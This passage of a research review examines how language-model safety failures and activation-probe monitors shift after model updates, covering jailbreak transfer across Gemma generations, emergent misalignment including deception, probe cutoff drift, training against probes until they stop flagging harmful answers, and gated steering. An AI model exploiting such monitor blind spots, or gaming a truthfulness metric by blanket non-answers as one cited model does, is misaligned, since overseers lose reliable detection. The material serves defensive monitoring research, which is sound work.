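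All of these models are small by current standards, and the experiment covered only refusal. The judge also missed many refusals, so it put the average failure rate at 53%. An audit against human labels lowered that to 28%. Human labels for four of the models still showed a gap between models from the same run and models from different runs, so the judge didn't create the pattern.

The post-training seed changed only the order of the examples, which is a more important limit for developers. Real updates usually change the examples too, so 0.984 is close to a best case. Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data for one recipe and found nearly the same gap between the two kinds of pair. That shows the gap isn't peculiar to one safety dataset, but it doesn't show that the same prompts would fail after a switch to different safety data.

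Evidence from larger models is less controlled. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used an algorithm to evolve jailbreaks against four generations of Google's Gemma models (7 billion to 31 billion parameters). The jailbreaks drew harmful answers 12% to 34% of the time from the generation they were evolved against and 1.4% to 7.9% of the time from the others. Weak spots also changed between generations. Cybercrime attacks succeeded 83% of the time on Gemma 3 and 2% on Gemma 4, while the success rate of misinformation attacks fell only from 80% to 53%.

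Attacks tailored to one model would work less well on any other, and the generations differ in size, data and architecture, so these figures can't isolate the effect of retraining. Mitra ran the algorithm only three times per model and treats the differences between generations as directional. The replayed attacks got past refusal 44% to 52% of the time in Gemma 1 and Gemma 3, but most of the answers weren't harmful. Harmful answers may therefore carry over between models less well than failures to refuse, which is relevant to Chang and colleagues' results.

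Other kinds of failure also change unevenly between versions. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misconduct fell in five families and rose in four. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), attacks on newer GPT models became more successful when they included images and slightly less successful when they used text alone. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of security flaws in generated code, found that DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models changed in opposite directions on the same type of flaw. These comparisons suggest that results for subgroups can shift between versions, but all three use totals or broad categories, so they can't show whether individual prompts keep failing.

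### Emergent misalignment across seeds and models

Some failures appear only after fine-tuning, and their severity depends partly on chance. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on harmless instructions, using two datasets and five seeds for each. The models always became more harmful, but by different amounts. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 1B complied with from 73% to 82% of harmful requests depending on the seed, though randomness in generating answers may explain part of that difference.

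Whether a model appears to develop emergent misalignment can depend on the random seed. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. Three others did so with only one, so a single-seed study could have classified them either way. The training data mattered even more, since reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

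Models that look equally misaligned can have different faults. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They expressed each change as a fraction of how much worse the model could have become. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions that most studies use, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, and the behaviour that differed most was usually deception. Fine-tuning on insecure code gave an average score of zero on those eight questions, even though discrimination had risen by 0.18.

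Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of these differences may be the kind of chance variation that Schreiber and Goldstein observed. The two studies also seem to disagree about model size. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible (correlation 0.67), while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship. Both could be right, because Schreiber and Goldstein's consistent cases all involved models with more than 200 billion parameters, and the largest model in the other study had 70 billion.

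The evidence for a shared mechanism is better, at least among fine-tunes of one model. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5 3B on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. They ranked each copy's attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, by how far they pushed the model's activations towards misalignment. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three copies. Swapping these shared heads' outputs between copies partly preserved their effect, which suggests that they function similarly in each.

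The three datasets may be unusually alike, however, because they all consist of people asking for advice, and that format seems to matter. In Olmo 3.1 32B, Li and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.77 between the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice. The directions from medical advice and insecure code were nearly unrelated. When they rewrote the same content from advice into code, or from code into advice, misalignment fell by about half on average. A subgroup defined as "models with emergent misalignment" would therefore combine cases that may need different repairs.

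### A fair comparison with disease

Disease subtypes, like those of models, can change. Tumours evolve under treatment. In roughly half of the lung cancers that respond to gefitinib and then stop responding, the cells have acquired a second EGFR mutation, T790M, that makes the drug less effective. Doctors also revise the categories when a new treatment makes a different boundary useful, even if the tumours themselves are the same as before. For years they classed breast tumours with a little HER2 as HER2-negative, because trastuzumab didn't help those patients. "HER2-low" became a separate category after a newer drug, which uses the same antibody to deliver chemotherapy, extended their lives.

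The comparison with cancer is fairest when each model stands for a patient. Repeating the post-training is then like taking a second biopsy from the same tumour, and repeating the pretraining is like seeing a new patient with the same diagnosis. Oncologists expect the two patients' tumours to depend on the same gene, which a test can detect in both, but they don't expect every mutation to match. Similarly, subtypes may still exist even though two pretraining runs fail on different prompts. The open question is whether the runs share a mechanism that a developer could recognise in each.

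There is some evidence that the same prompts fail after retraining in the case of refusal. In 12 of their models, Chang and colleagues found the direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless requests. Removing it raised the average failure rate on plain harmful requests from 26% to 94%, but removing the direction taken from a different pretraining run had almost no effect. They then fitted a rotation to align the two models' activations on the same instructions. Removing the rotated direction had 90% of the full effect on average, compared with 4% when they fitted the rotation on mismatched instructions. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports a similar result for nine copies of the tiny model Pythia 70M. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on one copy failed on the others' activations until a rotation restored most of its accuracy.

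Models from different runs may therefore refuse in similar ways but fail on different prompts, although Chang and colleagues caution that a direction borrowed from another model can work without being the model's own. Unlike an EGFR test, a probe needs to be realigned or retrained for each new pretraining run. Most failure subgroups also come from a handful of models, whereas medical categories are based on thousands of patients.

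How much a developer can rely on an old subgroup of failing prompts therefore depends on what has changed. If they repeated post-training with nearly the same data, the prompts that failed last month will probably still fail. After a new pretraining run, the old list is a good starting point, but the developer has to measure the ranking again. Between product generations, even the broad categories of failing prompts may have changed. Drift in a probe's readings is a separate question.

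### When the same failure responds differently

A prompt that still fails after retraining may stop responding to a fix that used to work, or start responding to one that didn't. Similarly, whether HER2-low tumours responded to treatment depended on the drug, though the disease stayed the same. In models, however, the response to the same fix can also change.

In a small example, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's output. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports copy. The two copies had nearly the same failure rate and shared three of the five heads, yet one improved by 16 points and the other by 31. With only nine test prompts, the difference between these improvements has a standard error of about 8 points, and chance could explain it. The side effects of a fix can vary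 as well. Schreiber and Goldstein could prevent emergent misalignment in Qwen3-235B by stopping the fine-tuning early, but at that point the model had learned 97% of its coding task with one seed and 75% with the other.

The strongest evidence comes from *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026). Lu and colleagues trained copies of a partly pretrained one-billion-parameter model on a further 500 million tokens, about 1% of what it had already seen. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got text about harmful requests with critiques of unsafe answers. After identical instruction training, the two scored within about a point of each other on refusal, general ability and instruction following. Both then got the same further training, meant to make them more helpful, and refusal fell by 32.2 points in the web copy and 24.0 in the safety copy. When the further training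 was instead reinforcement learning on arithmetic, refusal fell by 16.9 and 6.1 points, although both copies learned the arithmetic equally well.

Lu and colleagues matched the copies only on overall rates, so the copies may already have been failing on different prompts. The training was not a safety fix, and the copy that kept more of its refusals also refused more harmless requests. The difference shrank from 9.1 points to 3.0 and then 0.5 as the extra text fell from 1% of the earlier training to 0.1% and then 0.01%, so a small final batch may have little effect on a model trained on trillions of tokens.

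Even so, the experiment exposes a weakness in the risk-only formula, which multiplies a unit's failure rate by a constant. The formula would predict the same effect for both copies and be wrong about at least one. A predictive marker would have to differ between the copies before the further training began. Lu and colleagues matched the copies on behaviour, but their activations might have differed in a way that could serve as a marker.

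## Keeping the panel accurate after a model update

A model update changes the activations that the panel measures, so the panel may miss prompts that still fail. Medical laboratories have a similar problem when a new batch of test chemicals arrives. Technicians measure stored samples whose values they already know, and if the results are 10% too high, they correct the instrument. A developer can check a probe the same way, using stored prompts that the old model has already scored.

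A model update can make a probe rank prompts less accurately, which lowers its AUC. It can also shift all the scores together, which preserves the ranking but leaves the old cutoff in the wrong place. Researchers measured both problems in 2026, but mostly with probes that detect harmful or sensitive text. None of their experiments tested whether a panel could still predict the response to a safety fix.

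### How often updates damage the ranking

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (June 2026), Duan trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, updated the models, and then applied the probes unchanged. The four kinds of probe detected harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and the difference between unsafe requests and safe ones that sound alarming.

Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. Six came from three LoRA fine-tunes (on general instructions, safety and privacy), each tested with the added weights kept separate and then merged into the model. The last was QLoRA, which fine-tunes an already quantized model. Testing five versions of each probe at six layers across these updates produced 2,520 test cells. Duan counted a fall in AUC of 0.05 or more as a large drop and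 considered a probe unusable if its AUC ended below 0.70.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Unusable probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, five forms | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The 2,520 cells contain much less independent evidence than their number suggests, because they cover only 84 combinations of model, kind of probe and update, and 24 of those are merged versions that gave almost the same results as the separate ones. But the contrast between quantization and fine-tuning appeared in both models. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) also found that quantization had little effect. Storing Llama 3.1 8B's weights at 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 changed the separation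 between contrasting concepts by at most 4.4%.

The damage also depended on what the probe detected. AUC dropped by 0.05 or more in 57% of cells for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for the contrast between unsafe and alarming-sounding requests. Safety training did little harm to the probes for that contrast, although it targets closely related behaviour, while privacy training did the most harm to the personal-information probes. The topic of the training data therefore does not reliably predict which probes will fail.

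Duan built a better predictor of how a probe's AUC changes after an update, using information available before anyone tests the updated model, such as the kind of update, the layer and the probe's original accuracy. Its predictions had rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.72 with the actual changes when Duan held out an update, a kind of update, a kind of probe or a model. For a held-out model, it barely beat a table of past averages (0.67 against 0.64). A developer with many probes could use these predictions to decide which to check first, but would still have to check them all.

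### The signal usually moves

Duan retrained probes on the updated models' activations and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC in the 42 cells tested. The updated models' activations still separated the two kinds of prompt, but along a different direction. Later training can also make a property easier to detect. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained new probes at each stage of OLMo 3's development to tell whether statements were true, and the probes made fewer errors on the post-trained versions than on the base model.

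A model update can also rotate a direction without making the probe much less accurate. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to detect unsafe requests, then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: the developer's chat model and a model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

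This is possible because a simple probe's score is a weighted sum of the activations, and movement at right angles to the weights leaves that sum unchanged. If the safe and unsafe prompts formed two round clouds, the rotations in the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning (30° to 35°) would have left the old probes with 82% to 86% of the separation a newly trained probe could find. The old probes kept 88% to 98%, so part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect their scores. The angle also didn't predict the change in AUC, so a developer has to test the probe itself.

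Tsatsos's probes may have lasted better than Duan's because they were measured at a different position. Duan used the last token before the model answers, while Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that base-model probes kept working after post-training when they measured activations within the text, but worked less well at the position where the model forms its answer. The studies also used different models and data, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, a panel's designer may face a trade-off, because the position that changes most could also be the most informative about what the model will do.

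Panels built from SAE features also need checking, because a cutoff on how strongly a feature is active may become wrong after fine-tuning even if the feature keeps its meaning. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues argue in *Feature Drift* (2026) that features found in a base model remain relevant after fine-tuning, but that the model activates them in different patterns.

### How a cutoff drifts while AUC stays the same

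Shire and Kim (November 2026) studied the cutoff directly in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each probe's cutoff to flag 1% of benign prompts, and then replaced the model with a publicly released successor. Their main results cover 16 updates, two of which they tested on two datasets, making 18 cases.

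The worst case was the update from base Mistral 7B to its instruction-tuned version. The false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC fell by 0.0058, from 0.917 to 0.911. AUC changed by no more than that in the other 17 cases. All 18 probes would have passed Duan's two tests, which check for a large drop and for an unusable probe.

A worked example shows how this can happen. Let the scores of benign prompts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful prompts a curve with the same spread and mean 2. Flagging 1% of benign prompts requires a cutoff of 2.33. With equal spreads,

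AUC = Φ((difference between the means) / (√2 × standard deviation)),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Here it is Φ(1.41), or 0.92. The formula uses only the difference between the means, so moving both curves by the same amount can't change it. The table keeps the cutoff at 2.33 except in the last row.

| Situation | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUC |
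|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.0% | 37% | 0.92 |
| All scores rise by 1 | 9.2% | 75% | 0.92 |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.04% | 9.2% | 0.92 |
| All scores rise by 1, and so does the cutoff | 1.0% | 37% | 0.92 |

The second row resembles the Mistral result, in which the share of harmful prompts flagged rose from 40% to 79%. Scores can also fall, as they did between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of the instruction-tuned Mistral. The probe caught 74% of harmful prompts before that update and 37% after it, while the false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its earlier level. AUC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973, so a developer who monitored only AUC would not have noticed that the probe now missed most harmful prompts.

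A change in the spread of the benign scores also affects the false-positive rate. If the scores in the example became 20% more spread out around the same mean, the rate would rise from 1% to 2.6%. Shire and Kim estimated the false-positive rates for 63 combinations of update and layer using only the mean and spread of the benign scores. Their estimates were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rates 90% of the time, compared with 73% when they used only the mean.

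### Which updates move the cutoff most

The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine cases in Shire and Kim's first group, which mostly compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. In the second group, which mostly compared successive instruction-tuned versions, the rate doubled in two of nine cases and fell by more than half in one. The groups also differed in prompt formatting, so the kind of update may not fully explain the difference.

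The pattern is similar across the training steps of a single model. In OLMo 2, the false-positive rate rose almost sixfold with supervised fine-tuning, when the prompt format also changed, and by only about 5% at each of the next two steps. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested whether probes on OLMo 2 could recover information given earlier in the text, and also found the largest change at supervised fine-tuning, where probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 before levelling off.

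Training for safety seems to move the cutoff further than general training does. Shire and Kim fine-tuned copies of Mistral 7B on general instructions or on safety data. On average across layers, the false-positive rate missed its target by a factor of about 1.5 after general training. After training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, it missed by a factor of 5 to 10. They ran each kind of training only once, so some of this difference could be luck. Still, many safety fixes are fine-tunes of this kind, so a developer who adopts a successful fix may make the old cutoff useless for the next enrichment trial.

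### Realigning the activations or resetting the cutoff

Duan reaches a different conclusion from Shire and Kim about how to repair a probe. Duan recommends realignment, in which the developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a map *A* that converts each new activation *h* into an approximation of the old one. The old probe then scores *Ah* instead of *h*. Of 216 cells, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired them all.

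Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or raised AUC above 0.70. The results were much better than this lenient standard required. The personal-information probes, which had degraded most, returned to an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

Shire and Kim tested realignment on 27 updates and fine-tunes, keeping the old cutoff. With a map fitted by ridge regression, which can stretch and shrink the activations, the false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. With a Procrustes map, which mainly rotates the activations, it was off by that much in 13. AUC was high both before and after realignment.

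These results are compatible, because Duan judged the repair by AUC alone, while Shire and Kim judged it mainly by the false-positive rate. Realignment can restore a damaged ranking without returning the scores to their old scale, so a developer who realigns a panel still has to check its cutoff.

Resetting the cutoff is simpler. The developer scores stored benign prompts with the updated model and picks the cutoff that flags 1% of them. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 prompts in the nine cases of their first group and got average false-positive rates of 0.98 to 1.02 times the target. But a reset doesn't improve the probe's ranking of prompts. In the worst Mistral case, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts after the reset, compared with 40% before the update.

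Those averages also make a single reset look more precise than it is, because each comes from 1,000 random divisions of the prompts. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for the number of benign prompts needed:

*n* ≈ 4 / (*r*²*p*),

where *p* is the target rate and *r* is the acceptable relative error. For a 1% target, 1,600 prompts keep the rate within about half of the target in either direction, and 6,400 keep it within a quarter. With 1,000 prompts, one reset could easily leave the true rate anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%.

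An enrichment panel needs fewer prompts because it usually flags a larger share of them. For common outcomes, the rule becomes *n* ≈ 4(1 − *p*) / (*r*²*p*), where *p* is the share flagged and *r* is the relative margin of error. If the panel should flag a quarter of prompts, 1,200 are enough to keep the share between about 22.5% and 27.5% (*r* = 0.1). The prompts should be an unselected sample of the trial's population, because the panel is meant to flag a fixed share of that population, not of benign prompts.

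The stored prompts must also resemble the ones on which the developer will use the panel. Tsatsos set cutoffs that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one collection, but with the same model, those cutoffs caught only 19% to 34% of the unsafe prompts in another. For some repairs, live traffic isn't a safe substitute for a stored sample. Shire and Kim tried rescaling the activations to match the updated model's averages, which worked fairly well with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. But when only 1% of the prompts were harmful, as in ordinary traffic, the false-positive rate rose to between 5 and 24 times its target.

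A developer who trains the model to lower its panel score should expect to retrain the panel. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that training a model against a fixed probe lowered the scores of both harmful and harmless answers until the probe stopped flagging the harmful ones, even though the two groups remained separable.

### Moving a probe to a different model

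Realignment is harder when the successor comes from a separate pretraining run, since even the number of activations may differ. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid the problem by describing each text through its similarity to a fixed set of reference texts, called anchors. They run 300 to 600 anchors through each model, join the activations from all its layers into one long list *g*, and describe a new text *x* by

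[angle between *g*(*x*) and *g*(*a*₁), …, angle between *g*(*x*) and *g*(*a*ₖ)],

where *a*₁ to *a*ₖ are the anchors. Every model then produces *k* numbers with the same meaning, so a probe trained on one model can score texts from another without any new labels.

In tests with six models, probes for unsafe answers kept 85% of their above-chance AUC when transferred to another model. On one dataset, AUC fell from 0.949 to 0.864, which kept 81% of the margin above 0.5. Results were worse for three models from other families, where AUC on the same dataset ranged from 0.575 to 0.792, but these estimates are rough because the models gave few unsafe answers. Probes that predicted whether a maths solution would be correct failed when transferred to OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, with an AUC of 0.524. A probe trained on that model's own activations reached about 0.785, so the activations contained information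 about correctness that the transferred probe did not detect.

*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) instead fits a rotation between two models using 600 unlabelled sentences. Across six models from four families, probes transferred this way kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance AUC of probes trained on the new model, for properties of the prompt such as whether it was unsafe. Their AUC was also 0.11 to 0.19 higher than with relative representations, depending on the kind of probe. More flexible maps matched the 600 sentences better but transferred the probes worse.

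The results were weaker for sycophancy, here meaning that a model changes its answer to agree with the user. A standard probe trained on the new model predicted this with an AUC of 0.82, while a transferred probe reached 0.62. For a simpler probe based on the difference between two averages, AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.71. Part of the loss arose because the models changed their answers on different prompts. For the simpler probe, this explained about a third of the loss across all prompts, and almost all of it in a subset where the user's suggestion was wrong for every model. The test covered only 32 claims and four models, but a panel for predicting response would face the same difficulty, because whether a fix helps on a prompt, unlike whether the prompt is harmful, depends on the model.

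Transfer also saves little labelling. Alpman and Altun's transferred probes did about as well as probes trained on 4 to 57 labelled examples from the new model, depending on the task. They recommend retraining whenever the original labelled texts are available, and using transfer when those texts have been deleted or are private.

### Why a predictive panel needs new responses

After a model update, the developer has to measure a predictive panel's labels again because they are one model's responses to one fix. Retraining a harm detector is easy because the old labels remain correct. For example, a request for help with a poisoning is harmful before and after an update.

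A probe can stay accurate while the model's behaviour changes, so a developer who checks only the probe can miss the change. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* followed a version of OLMo 3 through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's accuracy in recalling information from its context fell from 59% to 51%, but the accuracy of probes for that information showed no trend.

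Some probes can predict a model's own results. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes on early checkpoints of Apertus 8B to predict whether the model would succeed at a task. On later checkpoints, the probes had AUCs of 0.716 to 0.768. This is closer to what an enrichment panel has to do, but the experiment didn't test a fix, so these probes are only prognostic.

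A small paired test can show whether a panel still predicts response. The developer should first reset the cutoff, since a drifted one would put some prompts in the wrong group. The developer could then sample 100 flagged and 100 unflagged prompts and draw 20 answers per prompt with the fix and 20 without it, or 8,000 answers in total. If the measured responses have a standard deviation of 20 points in each group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 20 × √(2/100), or about 2.8 points. That is precise enough to detect a gain 11 points larger in flagged prompts than in unflagged ones.

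### A schedule for revalidation

After every update, the developer should score the stored prompts and run the paired test. If only the share of flagged prompts has changed, a new cutoff is enough. If the difference in gain between flagged and unflagged prompts has shrunk, the developer has to retrain the probe on new responses and validate it on other prompts. The developer needs a new trial if the fix has changed or if its average effect no longer matches the original trial's result.

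The kind of update suggests how much work to plan for. The defaults below are judgements based mainly on studies of harm detection, so the paired test result should take precedence when it differs from them. The second row also relies on *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026), which found that supervised fine-tuning changed safety behaviour more than reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers did.

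| Update | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization of the same checkpoint | Recheck | Large drops in AUC in 1.9% of Duan's cells |
| Further preference tuning or reinforcement learning on an instruction-tuned model | Recheck | Small changes in false-positive rate at the later steps of OLMo 2 |
| General supervised fine-tuning, including LoRA | New cutoff, and a retrained probe if the paired test fails | Large drops in 43% of Duan's LoRA cells |
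| QLoRA, or a new SAE, layer or prompt template | Retrained probe | Large drops in 54% of QLoRA cells; the other changes alter the panel's measurements |
| Safety training, including adoption of the tested fix | New trial | The remaining failures, and the next fix, may be different |
| Instruction tuning of a base model, a new pretraining run or a different model | New trial | Responses measured on the old model may no longer apply |

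Each recheck should compare the new model with the version the developer used to validate the panel, not just with the previous release. In the bell-curve example, an update that raises every score by a tenth of a standard deviation increases the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.3%, which would pass most checks. Ten such updates raise every score by one standard deviation and increase the rate to 9.2%.

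## Deciding where to apply the fix

A panel that still works after an update lets a developer apply a fix only to the prompts it flags. Whether this is better than applying the fix everywhere depends on how much damage the fix does on prompts that don't need it, and on how many of the prompts that do need it are flagged.

### Three policies for one fix

Suppose a model receives 10,000 prompts, and 30% of them are marker-positive. The fix cuts the failure rate from 5% to 1% on those prompts but raises it from 1% to 1.2% on the rest. It also causes over-refusal on 3% of the prompts that receive it. The table compares three policies using these invented rates. The last row shows the guided policy after drift has made the panel miss half the prompts it should flag.

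| Policy | Failures, marker-positive | Failures, marker-negative | All failures | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 150 | 70 | 220 | 0 |
| Fix everywhere | 30 | 84 | 114 | 300 |
| Fix only where the panel is positive | 30 | 70 | 100 | 90 |
| The same, with half the positives missed | 90 | 70 | 160 | 45 |

While the panel works, the guided policy has the fewest failures and less than a third of the over-refusals that come with fixing everything. But its lead in failures is only 14. If the panel finds a share *s* of the prompts it should flag, then

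guided failures = 220 − 120*s*,

which exceeds 114 once *s* falls below 0.88. Drift can be much worse than that. One Mistral update halved the share of harmful prompts that Shire and Kim's probe caught.

Even the drifted panel may be worth using if over-refusals do enough harm. Let *c* be the harm of one over-refusal divided by the harm of one failure. The total harm is 114 + 300*c* with the fix applied everywhere and 160 + 45*c* with the drifted panel, so the drifted panel is better when *c* is above 0.18. Above 0.35, applying the fix everywhere is worse than doing nothing. For failures that could cost lives, *c* is close to zero, and the developer should apply the fix everywhere unless recent tests show that the panel misses very few prompts. For a fix that prevents mild rudeness, *c* might exceed 1.33, in which case even the working panel does more harm than good.

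The developer can also move the cutoff. The FDA describes the same tradeoff for drugs, where a looser cutoff treats more non-responders and a stricter one excludes more responders. In the example, failing to apply the fix to one marker-positive prompt adds 0.04 expected failures, as does applying it to 20 marker-negative prompts. Applying it to those 20 would also cause 0.6 over-refusals. The best cutoff is therefore lower than the one that classifies the most prompts correctly, unless over-refusals are a serious problem.

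### When some failures cost more than others

Counting failures treats them all as equally harmful, which can lead to serious mistakes when the response to a flagged prompt, such as human review, is scarce. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) tested internal measurements by the decisions they led to. In one task, an assistant received pairs of requests for the same operation on the same resource, one with permission and one without. An unauthorised deletion counted as more harmful than an unauthorised read. A fixed rule blocked the 10% of requests with the highest scores and escalated the next 10%.

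A probe on Qwen2.5 7B separated permitted from forbidden requests perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. But its average loss, which counts missed harm and unnecessary interventions, was 3.334, slightly worse than the 3.176 for a score that ignored permission and used only the requested action. Half the requests were violations, and the rule could act on only a fifth of all requests, so it had to let most violations through, and the probe's score didn't show which were most serious. When Erramilli multiplied the score by the severity of the operation, AUC fell to 0.954, but the loss also fell, to 2.155, because forbidden deletions now ranked above forbidden reads.

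The best possible loss was 1.740. Multiplying Qwen's own output scores by severity gave a loss of 1.744, so the probe wasn't needed. However, Erramilli added that comparison after seeing the main results, and Qwen was asked directly for a verdict, which probably favours its output scores.

For a safety fix, the equivalent ranking is

priority = (predicted drop in failure rate) × (harm per failure).

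Cutting failures by 20 percentage points prevents 0.2 units of harm per prompt if each failure has a harm of 1, while cutting them by 5 points prevents 0.5 units if each failure has a harm of 10. Ranking prompts by the predicted drop in failures would therefore put the wrong one first, even if the panel predicted both drops perfectly.

Although the probe separated the two kinds of request perfectly within each of four subgroups, its scores ran higher in some subgroups than in others, a second fault that its AUC did not reveal. A single cutoff therefore sent 63.2% of the interventions to one subgroup and 18.4% to the one where both the operation and the prompt format were new. In that second subgroup, the loss was 5.007, compared with 3.059 for the score that ignored permission. A developer who uses one cutoff for every topic or language should check the scores in each.

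Choosing a monitor by AUC can also lead to the wrong choice when budgets are small, because AUC averages over the whole ranking and a small budget covers only the top. Erramilli had monitors choose 2% of code submissions to audit when 1% contained a backdoor. On Qwen3.5 9B, asking the model for a suspicion score gave a slightly higher AUC than a text classifier (0.876 against 0.868) but missed 12.2 backdoors on average, against the classifier's 9.1. The best place to measure also changed between versions. Probes on Qwen2.5 7B missed fewer backdoors when the model was not asked for a verdict on the code, while those on Qwen3.5 9B missed fewer when it was. So a developer should repeat the tests of both decisions and scores after an update.

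Every comparison should include the option of applying no fix. In another experiment, Erramilli compared methods for choosing which attention heads to switch off in GPT-2 to produce an effect of a given size. For the smallest target effect, the best method had a loss 29% lower than a standard alternative but 46% higher than doing nothing.

### Steering only when a condition is met

Developers can switch steering and system prompts on for one prompt and off for the next. Fine-tuning changes the weights used for every prompt, unless the developer keeps the LoRA weights separate and adds them only when the panel is positive. The panel is measured on the unmodified model, so the model would have to process each flagged prompt twice, once without the LoRA weights and once with them.

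Researchers have worked on selective steering mainly because constant steering does damage. In *IDEEA* (2026), a standard method for making Llama 2 7B more truthful also raised refusals to 31% of all answers. "I have no comment" is never false, so the model could score well on truthfulness by saying it.

A gate multiplies the steering by a number *g*, changing *h* to *h* + *g*α*v*. In conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2025, *g* is either 0 or 1. *GAPS* (2026) explains that CAST compares the current activations with a condition direction and steers only if they are sufficiently aligned. MERA (2025) doesn't steer when it can't find a correction with enough confidence. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) instead varies *g* with how strongly a probe detects unwanted content. It reports that this produces less toxic output and preserves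 performance better than CAST, MERA and AlphaSteer, which learns to leave benign prompts almost unchanged.

Other designs address particular weaknesses of a gate:

- *Dr. No* (2026), which steers models that answer questions about images, sets *g* from a few SAE features and can give it a minimum above zero. Every prompt then gets a little steering, which limits the damage when the gate misses one.
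- *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reduces *g* on prompts unlike the examples behind the steering vector, where its effect is hardest to predict.
- *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) first checks whether a prompt is about shutdown, then tries up to five strengths and uses the smallest that works.
- *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers towards a constructive alternative as well as a refusal, which could make each over-refusal less costly.

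Most of these gates detect a topic or unwanted content, so they select prompts by risk. Guan and colleagues found that this is enough for probe-triggered blocking. Steering, however, may have no effect on the response to a prompt that the gate correctly flags as risky.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026) encountered this problem in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They put 4,000 factual questions to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, with six attempts per question, and steered the models towards admitting ignorance. If a model never got a question right, they called its error uncertain when the main answer recurred in at most two of the other five attempts, and confident when it recurred in at least four. Steering raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by 18 to 44 percentage points on uncertain errors and by only 2 to 5 points on confident ones.

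Their gate was a probe applied to each question before the model answered. They trained it to recognise questions that the model never got right. Those questions include both kinds of error, so the training labels didn't separate the errors that respond to steering from the ones that don't.

Sadeghi and Becker decided before the experiment that the gate had to keep at least 80% of the benefit on uncertain errors and at least halve the number of correct answers lost to "I don't know". It met both criteria only in Qwen. Gating still helped when they matched the gated and ungated versions on correct answers lost. The gated version raised abstention by 29, 25 and 17 points in the three models, and the ungated version by 25, 12 and 15. This is some of the best evidence so far that an internal gate can improve a fix, although the gain was large in only one model and the fix concerned factual errors.

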